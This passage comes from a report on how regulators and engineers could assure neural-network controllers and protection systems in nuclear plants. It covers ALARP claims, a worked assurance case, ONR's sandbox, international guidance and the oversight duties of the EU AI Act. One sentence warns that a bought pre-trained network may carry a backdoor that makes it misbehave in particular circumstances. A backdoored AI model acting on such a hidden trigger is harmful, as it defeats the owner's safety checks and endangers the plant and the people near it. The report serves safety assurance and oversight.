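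A network's training data are in effect its specification, so Adelard would have developers show that the data are relevant to the plant, are trustworthy, and cover the conditions the network will face. Testing the network on a held-back part of the dataset, as developers often do, shows only that it fits that dataset. If the dataset has no readings from failed sensors, neither training nor testing will show how the network responds to a sensor failure.

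Developers may also need different data for training and testing. Adelard suggests including extra examples of leaks when training a leak detector, since leaks are rare in real records, but the data used to test its failure rate still has to contain a realistic proportion of leaks. Buying a pre-trained network adds further problems, because the supplier may not disclose its data and the network may contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances.

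The independent part of the test is easier to satisfy, but only for some networks. Adelard says reviewers can still prove that the program will not crash, but can often examine the trained model only by testing it. This fairly describes large image classifiers. For a controller with a few inputs, reviewers could also use neural network verification, with a different verification tool from the developers'.

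However, the reviewers also need a requirement to verify. If the developers could not write a complete specification, the reviewers will have trouble too, and both may overlook the same dangerous situation. An incomplete specification therefore weakens both parts of the two-part test, which depends on the parts having different weaknesses.

Adelard suggests that ONR consider replacing the two parts with more detailed claims about particular properties of a system. This would suit networks better in one respect, because engineers can sometimes prove a single property, such as that a valve never opens beyond a certain point, even if they can't specify everything the network should do. But the list of proven properties may omit one that is needed for safety.

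### Three ways to justify an unreliable component

British law requires the owner of a nuclear site to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means until any further reduction would take effort or money grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The law doesn't prescribe a particular technology, so an owner can in principle use an AI component that sometimes fails. Adelard identifies three claims that could justify using such a component, and expects most owners to need different claims for different hazards.

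An owner can claim that **failure of the AI is tolerable** because nothing it does can create a hazard. To support this claim, the owner must identify every possible output and show that each is safe. Even an AI that only sorts maintenance logs needs some analysis, since operators may act on its results. Frequent false alarms from a system with no safety role can put stress on operators and other equipment. Under ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, the owner also has to show why the AI is preferable to conventional equipment.

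If the AI can create a hazard, the owner can claim that **other components prevent the harm**. The evidence then has to cover how the plant detects the AI's failure, how long it has to respond, and whether it can reach a safe state. Adelard rates the risk of an AI system by how much its failure would affect safety functions and by whether monitors or people would detect the failure:

| Effect of an AI failure on safety functions | Detectable failures | Undetectable failures |
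|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| Minor | Low | Medium |
| Significant | Medium | High |

The rating leaves out how often the AI fails, because Adelard thinks this may be hard to determine. An AI that fails every day can get the same rating as one that fails once a century, so the table is useful for deciding how much evidence to demand but not for estimating risk.

The last option is to claim that **the benefit outweighs the remaining risk**. This is easiest to defend when the AI replaces something dangerous, such as a job that exposes workers to radiation. It is much harder to defend for an AI that guards against rare accidents. Suppose a type of accident happens twice in 10,000 plant-years, and an AI would prevent half of them, or one every 10,000 plant-years. The owner then has to show that the AI causes accidents less often than that. Service records alone could show this only after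 30,000 plant-years without an accident caused by the AI. The owner may have good evidence that the AI prevents accidents long before having any good evidence of how often it causes them.

Adelard recommends introducing AI in stages, beginning with systems that have little effect on safety. Systems that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits would come next, including an AI trip function backed up by a conventional system or an operator. AI that is hard to monitor would follow, if its failures would have limited consequences, for example because the plant has a safe state. Safety-critical AI would come last, and Adelard warns that the restrictions it needs might remove any advantage over conventional equipment. Adelard puts critical uses, such as AI in control rooms, in a phase three to ten years away, and thinks the British industry is still early in the first phase.

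### A case for an AI controller behind a conventional trip

Consider an AI that sets the valve supplying water to a steam generator. A conventional protection system trips the reactor if the water level falls too far. The owner wants to show that the AI leads to at most one unprotected event in 100,000 years. A short assurance case might have five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
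| The trip fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands | Design records, independent analysis, simulated demands, regular tests | Whether the simulated demands are realistic |
| The AI causes at most one demand in ten years | Simulations, trials, a rule for disconnecting the AI | Too little running time |
| **The trip works as well on demands caused by the AI as on others (weakest step)** | Analysis of everything the AI can do within fixed limits | Unforeseen states of the plant |
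| No single fault disables both the AI's limits and the trip | Separate sensors, power supplies and software | An overlooked connection |
| The other claims remain true | Frozen network, version checks, audits | Mistakes in maintenance |

If all of them hold, unprotected events occur at a rate of 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000 years.

Service experience alone would take decades to support the claim about the AI's demand rate, but the owner can enforce the claimed rate. If the plant returns to a conventional controller after the first demand the AI causes, and keeps that controller for at least ten years, the AI cannot cause more than about one demand a decade on average, however bad it is. A poor AI would still cost the owner money.

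The owner has no such rule for the type of demand. The figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from tests of familiar problems, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump. An AI that learned to save energy might run several quantities close to their limits at once without crossing any setpoint. If the reactor then tripped at the usual water level, the shutdown would begin from a worse state than the one assumed in the safety analysis. If half of the AI's demands are of this type and the protection is inadequate for 1 in 100 of them, the rate of unprotected events rises to about one in 2,000 years, 50 times the target.

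To strengthen this step, engineers could replace the AI with a program that searches for the most harmful commands the fixed limits allow, then check whether the trip still protects the plant. Testing how well the AI normally performs would add little. Engineers could also use a conventional monitor to keep the plant within the combinations of temperature, pressure and water level that the safety analysis covers. Both the adversarial test and the monitor support the case without requiring engineers to know the AI's failure rate.

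### What British regulators tried in 2025 and 2026

ONR reports that research has not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. The research also found that owners could use AI successfully in many nuclear applications if they combined it with other technology, and ONR now sees signs that suitable architectures may allow owners to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. These findings are compatible because the difficulty lies in trusting the AI component, and a suitable architecture reduces the need to trust it.

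The negative finding is based mainly on Adelard's research, which analyses the technology and existing methods rather than new experiments on a plant. ONR does not say which systems gave it grounds for optimism.

ONR also ran a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators discuss a new technology before anyone applies for approval. It ended in March 2026 after seven months and covered narrow, frozen networks that analyse images. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station brought the weld inspection case. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage old nuclear sites, brought the waste cases.

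| Task | Performance | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find defects in X-ray-type images of welds | Target: detect 90% of defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the defects and samples the cleared images |
| Judge how runny waste sludge is | Early target: at least two of every three drops correct | A qualified person decides how much to put in the container |
| Identify particular waste items for sorting | Currently detects about 80% | A gamma detector checks the items the AI identifies |

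ONR found no fundamental reason why these ideas would conflict with British rules, but stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position. Whether a system would meet the safety requirements depends on its detailed design.

The finding doesn't transfer to fast control. None of these systems acts on a running plant within seconds, and in some of them the AI had only a small role in safety. Protection systems must also be far more reliable. A weld inspector that finds 29 of 29 randomly chosen defects meets its 90% target with 95% confidence, while a protection system allowed 1 failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 successes without a failure. The checks also have gaps, because a gamma detector that examines only the items the AI picks out would not catch an item the AI missed.

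ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and wants owners to assess what each change affects. Adelard says that any change to the data or the training process probably does require complete revalidation. Both can be right if the owner separates changes to the network from changes to the system around it. Replacing a pump with an identical one may need only a few checks, but retraining produces a different network.

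The sandbox also highlighted that a supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret, even though the plant's owner remains legally responsible for safety. An owner who signs the contract before agreeing on access to the evidence may be unable to complete the assurance case.

### International positions

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, brought together regulators from several countries in a similar project called RegLab. The NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes an October 2025 workshop in Toronto where about 30 regulators, plant owners, vendors and technologists examined a hypothetical AI that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant.

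OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* covers a use that is closer to fast control than weld inspection is, although the AI only detects problems. The participants concluded that explanations of the AI's output are not enough for uses with high safety implications. They also wanted defence in depth and good evidence about data quality. They recommended that working groups develop guidance on verifying AI and on the practical limits of its use.

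Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes experts discussing an imaginary AI system. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers if an owner used the AI to justify running the plant closer to its limits. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model, or using it only to supplement conventional analysis. This is sensible, because an AI that doesn't control any equipment can still reduce safety if people trust it enough to give up some of the plant's margin. But the conclusions are expert judgement, not results from a working system.

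The second RegLab exercise also did not cover fast control. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting in Korea about AI agents that plan maintenance, some supervised and some fully autonomous. The NEA planned to consider remote operations next, which could be more relevant to systems like the one at PUR-1.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides to see whether they could accommodate AI. It concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, although some areas might benefit from clarification or more guidance. The NRC can therefore apply its existing rules to an application that includes AI, but the review did not establish that any AI protection system meets those rules or what evidence would be enough to show that one does.

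The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers less specific advice. ONR describes the IAEA's current publication as a broad introduction to AI in nuclear power that covers data, explanations and managing a system over its lifetime. In April 2026, the IAEA was still preparing a document on safety and security.

One of the main findings in *AI Reg Lab* (2026), from Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, is that AI should support decisions, not make them. Taken literally, that would exclude every AI controller that acts without approval. But Ofgem also says oversight should be proportionate to risk, and the grid already relies on relays that act without approval. An AI controller that adjusts a valve within fixed limits might need less oversight than an AI adviser whose recommendation could disconnect a city.

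### Standards and laws outside the nuclear industry

Engineers in many industries use IEC 61508, which defines the four safety integrity levels. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above, but it was not written with today's neural networks in mind.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. These correspond roughly to an AI trip, an AI controller behind a conventional trip, and an offline search for controller settings. The certification company Nemko notes that the document gives information and good practice, not mandatory requirements.

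A successor with the same title, TS 22440, is meant to go further, with one part on requirements. ISO/IEC registered that part as a new project in May 2024. As of April 2026, the part with worked examples was still a committee draft, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Adelard considers current AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for judging a system. Even a finished specification would be voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract required it.

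Aviation regulators have gone further in describing how a trained network should be developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence about the data, the training process and how well the network handles new inputs. This attempts to supply the part of production excellence that Adelard finds missing. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, and the agency proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses and treats networks frozen before service separately from those that keep learning.

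Neither document relaxes the binding rules for certifying aircraft. On an airliner, a failure that would prevent safe flight must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Learning assurance may improve a network, but there is no established way to show from a well-run training process that the network will fail that rarely.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, lists AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water as high-risk. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively, which includes understanding their limits, resisting over-reliance on them, overriding their output and stopping them safely. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI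 built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Aviation mostly follows its own rules.

The oversight duty allows for differences in risk, autonomy and context, and does not require a person to approve every output. A fast controller could therefore comply if people can audit it, set its limits and switch to a safe backup. The duty fits a protection system less well, because stopping one removes protection unless another system takes over. The Act's preamble also describes safety components of infrastructure as equipment that protects the infrastructure but is not needed for it to function. An AI protection system would probably count as a safety component, but an AI controller that the grid needs for normal operation might not, even if its errors were more dangerous.

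In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise owners to understand the AI's risks, check that they need it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

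| Source of expectations | Binding? | Meaning for a fast AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear safety law | Yes | The owner must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, by any suitable method |
| ONR's principles and guides | No, but inspectors use them | Software needs both parts of the UK test |
| NRC regulations | Yes | Existing rules also apply to AI |
| IAEA and RegLab publications | No | General advice and expert opinion |
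| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Conventional safety functions can surround the AI |
| Aircraft certification rules | Yes | The whole aircraft must meet the usual safety targets |
| EASA's and the FAA's AI guidance | No | Developers should justify data and training, and start with lower-risk uses |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with delayed dates | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems |
| 2025 guidance on operational technology | No | Owners should keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms |

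The binding texts mostly set the result an owner must achieve, and the detailed advice on AI is voluntary. This lets owners use new methods, but they may not learn whether their evidence is sufficient until a regulator has assessed a complete case.

### The cost of asking for too much or too little

Very strict demands for evidence can prevent improvements in safety. If the US Air Force had demanded statistical proof of Auto GCAS's 98% success rate before fitting it widely, most of the pilots it saved would probably have died. ONR expects owners to consider risks over a plant's whole lifetime. If AI helps to clear dangerous old waste sooner, delaying its use prolongs the risk from that waste.

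The argument for requiring strong evidence is that benefits are usually easier to see than rare failures. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Auto GCAS is an imperfect precedent for AI because engineers could analyse its rules. An owner who accepts weaker evidence for a neural network may be taking a risk that nobody has measured.

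As a compromise for early use, ONR suggests starting with stringent controls, collecting evidence, and removing any controls that prove unnecessary. This should work well for a controller, because it makes decisions all day and a monitor can record its errors. An owner could also connect an AI protection system to a reactor's sensors but not to its circuit breakers, and record each time the system would have tripped the plant.

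Ten reactors running this way for three years would provide 30 reactor-years of evidence. If the AI never called for an unnecessary trip in that time, the owners could be 95% confident that it would do so less than once every ten years per reactor. But if each reactor has one real demand every ten years, they would expect only three. Even if the AI recognised all three, its probability of missing the next one could still be as high as 63%, at the same level of confidence.
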